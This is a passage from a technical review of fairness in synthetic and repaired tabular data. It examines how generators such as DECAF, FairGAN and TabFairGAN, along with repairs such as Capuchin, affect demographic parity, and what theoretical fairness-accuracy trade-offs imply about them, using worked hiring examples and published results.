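Golob and colleagues describe the diffusion models' data as the fairest, but under parity, classifiers trained on it ranked people no better than chance on Adult and barely better on COMPAS. The average AUROC losses in the paper's summary, 0.07 for conditional fairness and 0.15 for parity, do not show this. The conditional version also lost far more AUROC on Adult than in van Breugel and colleagues' test. Golob and colleagues varied which attributes were protected and which were admissible, so the two tests did not always remove the same arrows from the causal graph.

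Each cut lowered AUROC about 2.5 times as much in the GANs and diffusion models as in the count-based generators. Golob and colleagues explain that a network trained with all its parents has to handle combinations of values absent from its training data, whereas a count-based generator leaves out the forbidden pair from the start.

Even the parity cuts left more than 60% of the COMPAS gap in place. One possible reason is that a classifier with almost nothing to learn picks up chance patterns in features that still differ by race, and a difference in either direction counts toward the gap.

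Adding differential privacy did not weaken the conditional cuts. The average gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 for ε from 1 to 1,000. This result is more encouraging than the earlier experiment in which a private generator undid a massaging repair. That generator had to preserve a repair already made to the data, whereas here the repair is part of the generator.

Two other recent generators use causal ideas without removing arrows from the causal graph. *Causal-Aware Tabular GANs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to make synthetic data follow that graph more closely, which would preserve any unfair paths in it. Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FairCauseSyn*, prompt a language model for records and check each batch for direct, indirect and spurious effects of the protected attribute. A spurious effect comes from a shared association with something else, such as age. They report a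 70% reduction in bias, which is a fall in the direct effect of sex from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points in data on only 299 heart-failure patients. The reduction also required a separate fair prediction method. With an ordinary random forest, the direct effect was larger after training on synthetic data (2.9 points) than on real data (0.6).

### What CFGAN enforces

CFGAN, which FairGAN's designers and a colleague introduced in 2019, was meant to generate counterfactually fair data. Abroshan and colleagues argue that it enforces a different, interventional condition:

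$$\Pr(Y=y \mid X=x,\, do(A=0)) = \Pr(Y=y \mid X=x,\, do(A=1))$$

This compares people who have the same features x after their group is changed, whereas counterfactual fairness starts from a person's actual features and lets those features change with the group.

Suppose men score ten points higher on a test than equally able women because men receive more coaching, and a university admits everyone who scores at least 60. The university rejects both women and men who score 55, so the interventional condition holds. But a woman who scored 55 would have scored 65 as a man and been admitted, so the rule is counterfactually unfair to her. A generator can satisfy CFGAN's condition and still reproduce the effect of unequal coaching.

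Abroshan and colleagues' own counterfactual generator represents whatever is unobserved about a person by a random value u. It generates that person's label twice, once for each group, and adds a penalty for any difference:

$$\lambda\,\big(G_Y(u,0) - G_Y(u,1)\big)^2$$

If the penalty reaches zero, no synthetic person's label depends on their group, which is stricter than the counterfactual formula requires. A test of the method used records of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades, with race as the protected attribute. The typical prediction error rose from 0.249 with real data to between 0.261 and 0.271 with synthetic data, depending on λ. Simulating a change of race from white to Black altered the predictions less than it altered those of models trained on real data.

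That simulation also needed a causal model. It assumed that an unmeasured "knowledge" of law influences test scores and grades in a particular mathematical form, and it used the same basic graph as the generator. If the graph is wrong, the check could be wrong in the same way.

### Errors in the graph

Data alone often cannot show which causal graph is correct. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of a coin toss Z that determines X, which in turn determines Y. Setting X to 0 makes Y 0. If Y is the coin toss instead, and it determines X, which determines Z, the records look the same, but setting X has no effect on Y.

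DECAF can still work when some arrows in its graph point the wrong way. Its cuts for parity and conditional fairness depend on which variables are associated, so any graph that implies the right associations will work. When van Breugel and colleagues randomly removed, added or reversed arrows in the credit graph, the repair still worked. Removing arrows made the synthetic data less realistic, but adding and reversing them did little harm. However, they added only arrows that created no new indirect paths from ethnicity to approval, which made the test easier. A missing arrow in the wrong place can make the repair fail. If the firm's graph had no arrow from sex to career breaks, DECAF would leave the arrow from career breaks to hiring, and the ratio would stay at 0.5.

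Abroshan and colleagues also found a gap in the proof of DECAF's main fairness result. The proof gives no reason why a relationship in the altered data should match the one in the real data. The result still seems to hold, because a classifier that uses only features independent of the protected attribute makes decisions that are also independent of it, whatever relationship it learns. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nothing limits how far the cuts can move the synthetic data from the real data. In their example, the distance can grow without bound.

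### Hidden common causes

An unrecorded cause can make a fair process look unfair. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues describe a college where half of the women and half of the men are qualified, and both departments admit all qualified applicants and no others. Half of the women but only a tenth of the men apply to department A, and 80% of these women and all of these men are qualified. Among those who apply to department B, 20% of the women and 44.4% of the men are qualified.

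Department A therefore admits 80% of its female applicants and 100% of its male ones, while B admits 20% of women and 44.4% of men. Both departments seem to favour men, although neither considers sex, because qualifications influence both where people apply and whether they get in. If the records omit qualifications, Capuchin will treat the difference as discrimination and repair data that came from a fair process.

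Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF with one hidden common cause by deleting education level from the credit data and its graph. DECAF still removed the bias they had added. But that bias ran directly from ethnicity to approval, and the graph correctly included this arrow, so the test provides little evidence about cases in which the hidden variable obscures which path is responsible for the bias.

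### Disagreement about which paths are legitimate

Even a perfectly accurate causal graph doesn't determine which paths to cut. For Berkeley, treating department as admissible makes sense if the question is whether departments discriminated. Someone could reasonably call department inadmissible if they think that the university gave too few places to the fields women chose, or that schools had steered women away from other fields.

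The experiments involved similar choices. On Adult, Capuchin and DECAF's conditional version allowed sex to affect income through occupation and working hours. On COMPAS, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues allowed race to affect predictions through prior convictions, though they acknowledged that race can influence convictions too. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, allowing that path leaves the effect of unequal policing in the repaired data.

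In US employment law, a requirement with a disparate impact has to pass the business-necessity test, but a user can put a feature on the admissible list without any evidence that it would pass.

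## Why fair training data can still give unfair decisions

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied to a firm. Sixty of the men and 20 of the women had a trade qualification, and the firm hired only those 80 people, so the disparate impact ratio was 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. Shuffling the sex column gives each record the sex of a random applicant. On average, 40 of the 100 records marked "woman" and 40 of the 100 marked "man" are then labeled as hired, so the ratio in the training data is 1. But a classifier trained on the shuffled data still learns to hire people with the qualification. It will select 60% of the actual men and 20% of the actual women, a ratio of 0.33.

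Nobody can predict a random sex column, so the balanced error rate would be 0.5. The data would therefore get a perfect result from a certificate based on that rate, even though the features reveal as much about real applicants' sex as before.

A generator can also learn to shuffle the sex column. Besides the shortcut that assigns sexes at random, Xu, Yuan and colleagues tested a simplified FairGAN with two discriminators. One is trained to tell generated records from real ones without the sex column, and the other to predict the sex of generated records. They prove that, under ideal training, the generated records for each sex are the same mixture of real women's and real men's records, which amounts to shuffling. A linear support vector machine trained on this data had a demographic parity gap of 0.007 on synthetic records and 0.158 on real ones. The full FairGAN avoids this outcome because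 its first discriminator also receives the sex column, so records marked "woman" have to resemble those of real women.

### Fair labels from TabFairGAN

TabFairGAN keeps the sex column meaningful and penalises the gap between the sexes in the generated labels. Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues reproduced some of TabFairGAN's published results in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (2022). They compared the gap in the synthetic labels with the gap in the decisions that classifiers trained on the synthetic data made on real data. Over most of the range between high accuracy and high fairness, the gap in the synthetic labels was small, but the gap in the classifiers' decisions could still be large.

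There were two exceptions. With a weak penalty, the synthetic data was itself unfair, so no one would have been falsely reassured. With a very strong penalty, the generator collapsed to the most common label, so the gap vanished. The problem therefore affects the settings a publisher would want to use. Similarly, in a 2025 comparison by Panagiotou and colleagues, TabFairGAN left most of the gap on the Dutch census.

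A classifier can also give nearly everyone the same answer. Abroshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on FairGAN's version of Adult and measured a gap of only 0.029. But the precision and recall they report imply that it predicted a low income for about 98% of people, compared with the 76% who have one in Adult. With so few people predicted to have a high income, a gap of 2.9 percentage points could still mean that almost all of them are men. With a neural network instead, the average gap rose to 0.157, close to the 0.185 for real data, and varied greatly between runs.

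### Fair with respect to which population?

The shuffled data is fair with respect to its own sex column but not with respect to real applicants. Van Breugel and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of fair synthetic data. The synthetic distribution P′ is fair with respect to P, the population the classifier will make decisions about, if the best predictor trained on P′ meets the chosen fairness criterion when applied to P.

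If P and P′ are the same, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because anyone can make a dataset fair with respect to itself by randomising or deleting the protected attribute. The definition is about the best predictor because a data publisher may not trust users to care about anything but performance.

Van Breugel and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for fair decisions. For demographic parity, the condition requires every variable in the synthetic label's Markov boundary to be independent of the protected attribute among real people. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of variables that contains all the information the dataset has about the label. In the shuffled data, it contains only the trade qualification. The qualification is unrelated to the shuffled sex column, but three times as many real men as women have it, so the data fails the condition.

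DECAF cuts arrows in the causal graph until the synthetic data meets this condition. The result still depends on users finding the best predictor, which requires a flexible enough model and a lot of synthetic data. Real classifiers may fall well short of the best predictor, which may be one reason DECAF's parity cuts left most of the COMPAS gap in Golob and colleagues' tests.

Salimi and colleagues prove a related result for Capuchin, which makes the label independent of the protected attribute A and the inadmissible features N among people with the same admissible features R. A classifier trained on the repaired data will also be justifiably fair to new applicants if

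$$\Pr_{\text{new}}(A, N \mid R) = \Pr_{\text{repaired}}(A, N \mid R)$$

In the Berkeley example, the applicants to each department must have the same mix of sexes and hobbies as that department's repaired records. Capuchin's simplest repair, independent coupling, preserves this mix because it changes only the labels. The other two repairs preserve it only approximately. For example, if the MaxSAT repair deletes two rejected men from the records of a department with five male and two female applicants, three men and two women remain.

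A classifier that reproduced the repaired label rates exactly would use only the admissible features, so the mix of applicants would not matter. But real classifiers are approximate, and their errors may balance out in one mix and not in another. Salimi and colleagues expected some disparity to remain in their tests for this reason, and because they had not repaired the test records. On the Adult dataset, the remaining disparity was mostly not statistically significant and generally favoured women.

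### Three bounds for imperfect classifiers

Abroshan and colleagues look for guarantees that account for a classifier's errors. They define fair synthetic data as the distribution closest to the real one among those whose labels meet the fairness criterion. No dataset can stop a user from accepting only men, so they try to ensure that an accurate classifier will also be fair.

Their three propositions use the following quantities:

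- δ is the demographic parity gap in the synthetic labels.
- ε is the classifier's error rate on synthetic data.
- τ is the total variation distance between the synthetic and real distributions.
- p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. (In the third proposition, each is the smaller of the group's shares in the synthetic and real data.)

The first proposition limits the classifier's gap on synthetic data:

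$$\text{gap}_{\text{synthetic}} \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{p_0}+\frac{1}{p_1}\right) + \delta$$

The second limits its error on real data:

$$\text{error}_{\text{real}} \le \varepsilon + 2\tau$$

The third limits its gap on real data:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{real}} \le \text{gap}_{\text{synthetic}} + \tau\,h, \qquad h = 2\left(\frac{2+p_0}{p_0^2}+\frac{2+p_1}{p_1^2}\right)$$

Together, these limits imply that a classifier will be both accurate and fair on real data if ε, δ and τ are all close to zero. But they need to be very close to zero for the limits to be useful. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and a logistic regression is wrong about 15% of the time. If it did equally well on synthetic data, the first limit would be 0.15 × (3 + 1.5) = 0.675, plus any gap in the labels. Even with perfectly fair labels, this limit would guarantee only that the classifier's gap is at most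 67.5 percentage points.

The limit is higher than it needs to be because the formula counts each error twice, as if all the errors fell on women and all of them also fell on men. Counting each error once lowers the limit to 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, which is the gap if all the errors are wrongly rejected women. That is still far too high to be reassuring. The original formula guarantees a gap below 10 points only if the error rate is below 2.2%, but even strong classifiers get about 13% of cases wrong on Adult.

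The actual gap can be far below the limit. For the linear support vector machine trained on FairGAN's data, the first proposition allows a gap of about 0.83 on synthetic records, but the measured gap was 0.037.

The error rate is also a poor guide because fair labels can be impossible to predict accurately. In the earlier example, when Capuchin treated career breaks as inadmissible, every applicant had a 40% chance of a positive label. Even the most accurate classifier then has a 40% error rate, although it treats everyone alike. Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate classifier may not exist, and suggest proving similar results for the best possible one.

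### Why closeness to the real data is not enough

The limit in the third proposition is even looser. For groups of one third and two thirds, h is 54, so a total variation distance of 0.01 raises the limit by 54 percentage points. A more careful calculation again gives a tighter limit. If the generator keeps the groups' shares of the population unchanged, the gap can rise by at most τ divided by the smaller group's share, which is 3τ for these groups.

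But making the labels fair requires the synthetic data to differ from the real data. The gap in Adult's labels is about 0.195. The smallest change that closes it gives positive labels to another 19.5% of the women, who are a third of the population, so τ is at least 0.065. Multiplying this by 3 gives 0.195, the gap that the repair was supposed to remove. For groups of any size, the change needed to make the labels fair is large enough to make a guarantee based on overall distance useless.

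The actual gap can come close to this worst case. Applying Kamiran and Calders' weights to the data from the firm that hired only people without a career break gives a total variation distance of 0.12. On the weighted data, the rule "no break, hire" selects 40% of each sex. Because 40% of the applicants are women, the gap among real applicants could be as high as 0.12/0.4 = 0.30. The actual gap is 0.25.

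A generator can avoid this conflict by reproducing each group's features exactly and changing only the labels. A classifier makes its decisions without a new applicant's label, so its gap on real people equals its gap on synthetic records unless the features within each group have changed. Reweighing does not meet this condition because it raises the share of women without a career break from 25% to 40%, so the classifier learns from a group of women unlike the real applicants.

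FairGAN deliberately changes the features. In one test, Xu, Yuan and colleagues used a single feature with values centred on 1 in one group and 3 in the other, and FairGAN gave both groups similar distributions. A classifier trained on such data can still treat real groups unequally, contrary to what the researchers concluded. For example, if both synthetic groups are centred on 2 and everyone above 2 has a positive label, the classifier will accept about half of each synthetic group. But it will accept more than 90% of the real group centred on 3 and less than 10% of the one centred on 1. FairGAN's theory therefore does not guarantee the small gaps found in experiments on real Adult records.

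Newer generators that remove group information from the features raise the same concern. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data Generation* (2025) presents FLIP, which first learns to represent the data accurately and then separates the protected attribute from everything else. It does this without information about which column a user will want to predict. But a classifier trained on FLIP's data will make decisions about real applicants, whose features will still be related to the protected attribute.

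### Equalising the scores before drawing the labels

Changing only the labels can make label rates equal across groups, but this does not ensure equal selection rates. Suppose every woman in a dataset has a 40% chance of a positive label, while half of the men have an 80% chance and the other half have no chance of one. The label rate is 40% for both sexes. A classifier that estimates these chances perfectly will select half of the men and no women at a threshold of 0.5, but half of the men and all of the women at a threshold of 0.3.

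Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, call data "naively fair" if it has equal label rates but doesn't lead to fair predictions. Their remedy is to equalise the whole distribution of scores. They aim for strong demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates at every threshold t:

$$\Pr(Z \ge t \mid A=0) = \Pr(Z \ge t \mid A=1) \quad \text{for all } t$$

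Here Z is the classifier's score. The method has three steps:

1. It generates synthetic records and trains a classifier on them to estimate each record's chance of a positive label.
2. It compares 100 evenly spaced percentiles of the women's scores with the same percentiles of the men's, and fits a function that converts one set into the other.
3. It applies this function to each synthetic woman's score and draws her label using the new probability.

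This method is like Feldman and colleagues' quantile repair, but it changes the scores instead of the features. It moves women's scores all the way to the men's distribution, whereas quantile repair moves both sexes to a point in between. On the Adult dataset, the share of women with high income rises from 11% to about the men's rate of 30%. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how far the scores move. Users can change λ or choose a different protected attribute without retraining the generator.

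Krchova and colleagues tested the method on Adult and the Dutch census with four kinds of classifier. They trained on synthetic records, tested on real ones, and averaged the absolute gap over 101 thresholds from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for XGBoost on Adult and for LightGBM, a similar classifier, on the Dutch census.

| Training data | Adult: average gap | Adult: AUROC | Dutch census: average gap | Dutch census: AUROC |
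|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.198 | 0.929 | 0.288 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 | 0.140 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.019 | 0.864 |

The full correction removed more than 90% of the gap. The results were similar for the other classifiers and stable over ten synthetic datasets. The paper reports a maximum AUROC loss of 5 percentage points, but its own figures include a loss of 6.1 points for the random forest on the Dutch census.

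These results are much better than TabFairGAN's, but all three researchers worked for MOSTLY AI, the company whose generator they used. They also did not test naively fair data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from equalising the whole distribution instead of just the label rates. A small average gap can also occur alongside a low ratio of women's to men's selection rates at high thresholds. If a threshold selects 5% of men and the gap is 1.3 points, it selects 3.7% of women, a ratio of 0.74.

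Krchova and colleagues say that success requires the generator to preserve the real distribution and the user's classifier to predict the label about as well as the model that set the new probabilities. Their test made the second condition easy to meet, because that model, LightGBM, and all four classifiers were collections of decision trees. A simpler classifier might not learn the corrected scores as well.

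TabularARGN, a related generator from the same company, did less well in a later comparison by Panagiotou and colleagues. It left about 40% of the original gap on Adult and about three-quarters on the Dutch census. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one did not average over thresholds and TabularARGN may not use the same correction.

The correction also depends on whether the classifier can tell the groups apart. In the trade-qualification example, 60 of the 100 men have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, while only 20 of the 100 women have a score of 1. To match the men's distribution as closely as possible, the method gives the 80 women without the qualification a score of 0.5, so about 40 of them receive a positive label. Both sexes then have a positive label rate of 60%. But a classifier without the sex column cannot distinguish these 80 women from the 40 men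 who lack the qualification. Only 40 of these 120 people have a positive label, so the classifier gives them all a score of 0.33 and, at a threshold of 0.5, selects only people with the qualification. The disparate impact ratio among real applicants is still 0.33.

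## What demographic parity costs in accuracy

Some repairs bring a classifier close to demographic parity on real applicants. If the groups' base rates differ in the test records, some of that classifier's predictions must differ from those records. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum number of differences, but they are mistakes only if the records are right.

### The basic limit

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a classifier selects two groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

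The proof is short. Suppose a group has base rate b and the classifier selects a share s of it. If s is larger than b, at least s − b of the group must receive a positive decision despite a negative label. If s is smaller, at least b − s must receive a negative decision despite a positive label. Either way, the group's error rate is at least |s − b|. Under demographic parity, s is the same for both groups, so

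$$\text{error}_0 + \text{error}_1 \ \ge\ |s-b_0| + |s-b_1| \ \ge\ |b_1-b_0|$$

The last step holds because going from b₀ to b₁ by way of s cannot be shorter than going directly.

For the firm that hired 10 of 40 women and 30 of 60 men, the base rates in the records are 0.25 and 0.50, so the error rates must add up to at least 0.25. The three ways of reaching parity described at the start all meet this limit exactly, provided that the classifier otherwise follows the records:

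| How the firm reaches parity | Women's error rate | Men's error rate | Sum | Decisions that contradict the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 10 more women | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Hire 15 fewer men | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15 |
| Keep 40 places, with 16 for women and 24 for men | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 12 |

The sum weights both groups equally, but overall accuracy depends on their sizes. Overall error is lowest when all the errors are in the smaller group, so the minimum is that group's share of the population times the difference in base rates. For the firm, this is 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%.

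Approximate parity reduces accuracy less than exact parity does. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the classifier's demographic parity gap. To pass the four-fifths rule, the firm must fill its 40 places with 14 women and 26 men, which contradicts eight records, compared with twelve under exact parity.

On Adult, Oldfield and colleagues measured a difference of 0.195 between men's and women's base rates, so the error rates for men and women under any classifier with exact parity must add up to at least 0.195. Women are about a third of the dataset, so the overall error could still be as low as 6.5% if all the errors fell on them. Even strong ordinary classifiers get about 13% of cases wrong on Adult, so the limit doesn't prove that they would have to become less accurate to reach parity.

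Zhao and Gordon's experiment removed most of the demographic parity gap with little loss of accuracy. Without any fairness measure, their neural network's error rates for men and women already added up to 0.275, and its parity gap was 0.189. They then trained it against an adversary that tried to predict sex from the network's internal representation. At one setting, the gap fell to 0.032 while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. At the strongest setting, the error rose to 20.1%, but the gap was only slightly smaller, at 0.028.

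### Why repairing the data does not avoid the limit

The proof uses only the classifier's selection rate and the labels in the test records, so it holds however the classifier was trained. Reweighing, feature repair and synthetic data change the training data but not the test labels. If those labels have different base rates between groups, a classifier with exact parity must get some of them wrong.

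A repair can appear to avoid the limit if it also changes the test labels. Massaging, for example, gives 16 of the firm's 40 women and 24 of its 60 men a positive label. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would be 100% accurate on the massaged records but 88% accurate on the originals. The limit is also only the minimum loss of accuracy, and a repair can lose far more, as DECAF probably did on Adult when it cut every link that parity forbids.

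Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for data on which the trade-off disappears. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier for it is exactly fair, whatever the relative costs of the two kinds of error. For a single feature that follows a normal curve among the positive and negative members of each group, they give three conditions:

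- The odds of a positive label are the same in both groups.
- The distance between the positive and negative averages, measured in standard deviations, is the same in both groups.
- The ratio of the positive to the negative standard deviation is the same in both groups.

Reweighing meets only the first condition, so selection rates can still differ if the label is easier to predict in one group. The other two conditions make the label equally predictable in both groups.

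One method searches for the ideal distribution closest to the original one. The reported results show better fairness with no loss of performance, and sometimes a gain. The trade-off is absent on the new distribution, but if the original base rates differ between groups, a classifier with demographic parity still faces the same limit on accuracy measured against the original labels.

### What determines the size of the cost

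Menon and Williamson ask how much accuracy even the best possible classifier must give up. They stress that this cost comes from the problem and not from the technique. Let η(x) be the chance that a person with features x has a positive label, a(x) the chance that this person belongs to the advantaged group, and π₁ that group's share of the population. When both kinds of error cost the same, the best classifier accepts the person if

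$$\eta(x) \ >\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda\,\big(a(x) - \pi_1\big)$$

A higher λ gives more weight to parity. The threshold rises for people likely to belong to the advantaged group and falls for everyone else. If the classifier receives each person's group as an input, the rule reduces to one fixed threshold per group.

Each decision that the rule changes adds |2η(x) − 1| expected errors. Accepting a woman who has a 45% chance of a positive label raises the expected number of errors from 0.45 to 0.55, an increase of 0.1. If her chance were zero, accepting her would add one full error. Parity therefore reduces accuracy less when many people are close to the threshold than when the features predict almost every label with near certainty.

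In the career-break example, the features predict every past decision perfectly, so parity costs at least ten full errors. If the records instead contained nothing except sex, each woman would have a 25% chance of a positive label and each man a 50% chance. The best classifier would make 40 errors, and so would one that rejected everybody, so parity would cost nothing. (Neither classifier would be much use.)

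Menon and Williamson also prove that the curve of lost accuracy is convex when the gap is the measure of disparity. Each further point removed from the gap therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. They caution that this result does not apply to the disparate impact ratio.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best thresholds also depend on the groups' sizes. Each group's threshold moves in inverse proportion to its share of the population. With 40 women and 60 men, if the threshold for men is 0.6, the best threshold for women is 0.35. The women's threshold moves further because accepting one more woman changes the women's selection rate by 1/40, while rejecting one more man changes the men's by only 1/60. Reweighing the firm's records was equivalent to using thresholds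 of 0.6 for men and 0.33 for women, which is close to the best combination, but the women's threshold is slightly too low for the accuracy given up.

Their method estimates the whole curve from each person's group and probability of a positive label, without using the features. They compared the estimate with four existing methods on Adult and other data. Three of the four had higher error than the estimated minimum, and the fourth optimises a different lower bound. Many of the methods also fell short of the best unconstrained accuracy when the fairness requirement was too weak to matter. Part of the accuracy loss in published comparisons therefore comes from the methods, not from parity. But on Adult the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so a stronger model might have lower error than the estimated minimum.

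In simulations of online advertising, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that fairness cost more when men's and women's base rates were further apart, because enforcing it changed the decision for more users.

All these calculations assume that the true probabilities are known or easy to estimate. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study what happens with limited data when one model has to serve two groups. They define fairness as equal prediction errors, so their results do not carry over directly to demographic parity. They find that estimating from limited data affects the two groups' errors unevenly, and can even raise one group's error while lowering the other's. They advise collecting similar numbers of records from each group when the groups differ greatly and little else is known about them, even if one group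 matters more to the planner.

### When the cost is an artefact of the records

So far, an error has meant a disagreement with the recorded label. Suppose that half of each sex was truly qualified, 20 women and 30 men, and that the firm rejected ten of the qualified women because they had taken career breaks. The rule of hiring everyone without a career break still matches the records perfectly, while a reliable skills test would identify all 50 qualified people.

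| Classifier | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the truth | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Hires everyone who is qualified | 90% | 100% | 1 |

Parity raises true accuracy by ten percentage points, although it appears to lower accuracy by ten when predictions are scored against the records. Scored this way, the correct classifier has error rates of 0.25 for women and 0 for men, which is exactly Zhao and Gordon's limit, but every one of those errors is a mistake in the records.

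### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl ask whether adding a fairness requirement to training can recover the best classifier from biased records alone. In their model, the best classifier selects the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate e in both. The disadvantaged group is a share r of the population. Its truly positive records remain in the data with probability β₊ and its truly negative ones with probability β₋. Each remaining positive record then receives a negative label with probability ν.

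They prove that the most accurate classifier on the biased records that satisfies equal opportunity is the correct one if

$$(1-r)(1-2e) + r\big[(1-e)\,\beta_+(1-2\nu) - e\,\beta_-\big] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2e) + r\big[(1-e)\,\beta_- - e\,\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

If the first condition fails, rejecting everybody produces fewer recorded errors than the correct classifier does. If the second fails, accepting everybody does.

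To see why this works, suppose the firm rejected 15 of its 20 qualified women at random. A classifier that uses sex and the skills test makes 15 errors against the firm's records if it hires everyone who passed. It makes only five if it hires the men who passed and rejects every woman, so ordinary training would produce that classifier. But equal opportunity requires the same false negative rate for both sexes, so a classifier that rejects every woman must reject every man as well. That raises its errors to 35, which is more than the 15 made by the correct classifier, so training with this constraint would produce the correct one.

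The men's accurate records thus keep the classifier from rejecting all the women, provided there are enough men. With 40 women and 60 men, the method works however many qualified women the firm rejected, as long as it hired some. With 60 women and 40 men, it fails if the firm rejected more than five-sixths of the qualified women. If the best classifier is imperfect, the theorem still holds for any amount of bias when the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and e is below 1/4, or when the group is at most a quarter and e is below 1/3.

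Other fairness requirements recover the correct classifier less often. Equalised odds recovers it when records are missing but not when labels are wrong. If the firm wrongly rejected ten qualified women, the correct classifier accepts ten of the 30 women labelled negative and none of the men labelled negative. Measured against the recorded labels, its false positive rate is 1/3 for women and 0 for men, so it violates equalised odds.

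Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. It rules out the correct classifier when records are missing, as in the earlier example of the 20 qualified women, but allows it when labels are wrong. Wrong labels don't change who is in the data, so hiring everyone who is qualified still selects half of each sex. Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails under wrong labels too, but their counterexample involves missing records.

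Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give conditions under which demographic parity does recover the best classifier, and the firm with ten random wrongful rejections meets them. (The same conditions also hold in the example with missing records, where parity plainly excludes the correct classifier, so they seem reliable only for wrong labels.)

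### Where recovery stops working

The theorem requires labelling errors to be random among the qualified members of the group. This condition fails for the firm that rejected women because of career breaks. The rule "no break, hire" matches every recorded label, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds on the records despite being biased. It violates demographic parity, which could force the firm to hire ten more women, but the records don't identify the ten who are qualified. If the firm hired ten unqualified women instead, its true accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%.

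Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the other assumptions. They let the best classifier's chance of error vary from person to person, up to a limit. For arbitrary data, they prove a similar result if the classifier may decline to decide uncertain cases, or if small distortions of the data would not change which classifier is best. But every version requires the best classifier to be fair on the true labels, and when the true base rates differ, that classifier usually doesn't satisfy demographic parity.

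They also consider recurring bias, as when each year's decisions distort the next year's data, and derive the number of rounds after which recovery becomes impossible. This result is hard to reconcile with Blum and Stangl's original theorem. If records only go missing, several rounds are equivalent to one round with heavier losses, and the theorem still guarantees recovery when the disadvantaged group is small and e is low. In practice, a more serious problem may be that each round leaves fewer records, since the theorem assumes unlimited data.

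### Is the trade-off real?

People who regard parity as a correction point to cases where the records are known to be unreliable. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of US lenders that approved Black applicants less often than equally qualified white ones, so a classifier that departs from those decisions may be improving on them. In experiments with deliberately corrupted data, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrong labels harmed equal opportunity much more than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group did. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which concerns property tax assessments, cites several studies that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data.

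The opposing view is that parity causes errors wherever the groups really differ. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) objects that equal average premiums ignore differences in risk, so lower-risk customers subsidise higher-risk ones and may leave. (Ireland's private health insurance market has such a subsidy by design.) Some differences are hard to dispute, such as the much higher rate of breast cancer in women than in men. When the labels are accurate, the errors also affect particular people, as in the extra missed cases that Ionescu and colleagues found after reweighing.

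Both sides can accept Zhao and Gordon's theorem, because it holds for any set of labels. Applied to the true labels, it limits accuracy under parity according to the difference in true base rates, which is what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the 30 men the firm hired were the only qualified men, and an unknown number n of the 40 women were qualified, including all ten it hired. Copying the records then makes n − 10 true errors, while hiring 20 women, to match the men's rate, makes at least |20 − n|. Parity can therefore be more accurate than the records if more than 15 women were qualified, even if the true base rates differ, but not if fewer were.

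The firm could estimate n by testing some of the people it rejected. If ten of the 30 rejected women were qualified, and the firm reliably tested nine of the 30 at random, it would have only about a 1% chance of finding no qualified women. It should also test rejected men, since it may have made mistakes about them too. This is harder for lenders because they observe repayment only for people who received a loan. They would have to lend to some applicants they would normally refuse, or find out how those applicants repaid other lenders.

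Evidence from outside the dataset can also help. Blum and Stangl cite research showing that groups that commit some offences at similar rates are arrested for them at very different rates, which suggests that arrest records are poor labels for offending. A hospital could estimate how many cases of postpartum depression its records miss by screening a random sample from every group.

The labels in the Adult dataset record what people earned, so the difference of 0.195 is largely a real difference in income, and a classifier with parity will predict income less accurately than the best classifier without parity. But the pay itself may have been unfair, even where the labels record it correctly. Whether a classifier should reproduce the difference depends on what its predictions are for, and better evidence about the labels would not settle that.

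## How data repair compares with other methods and how stable its results are

If we accept a dataset's labels as correct, every method that reaches demographic parity has the same minimum loss of accuracy. Methods can still differ in how much accuracy they lose beyond that minimum, and in how reliably they close the gap between groups on new data.

### A comparison of eight methods

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight methods on the same data. Three change the data: reweighing, feature repair and learned fair representations. The last of these maps each record to a small set of prototypes that both groups should match equally often. Two others constrain the classifier during training, and the remaining three adjust its outputs.

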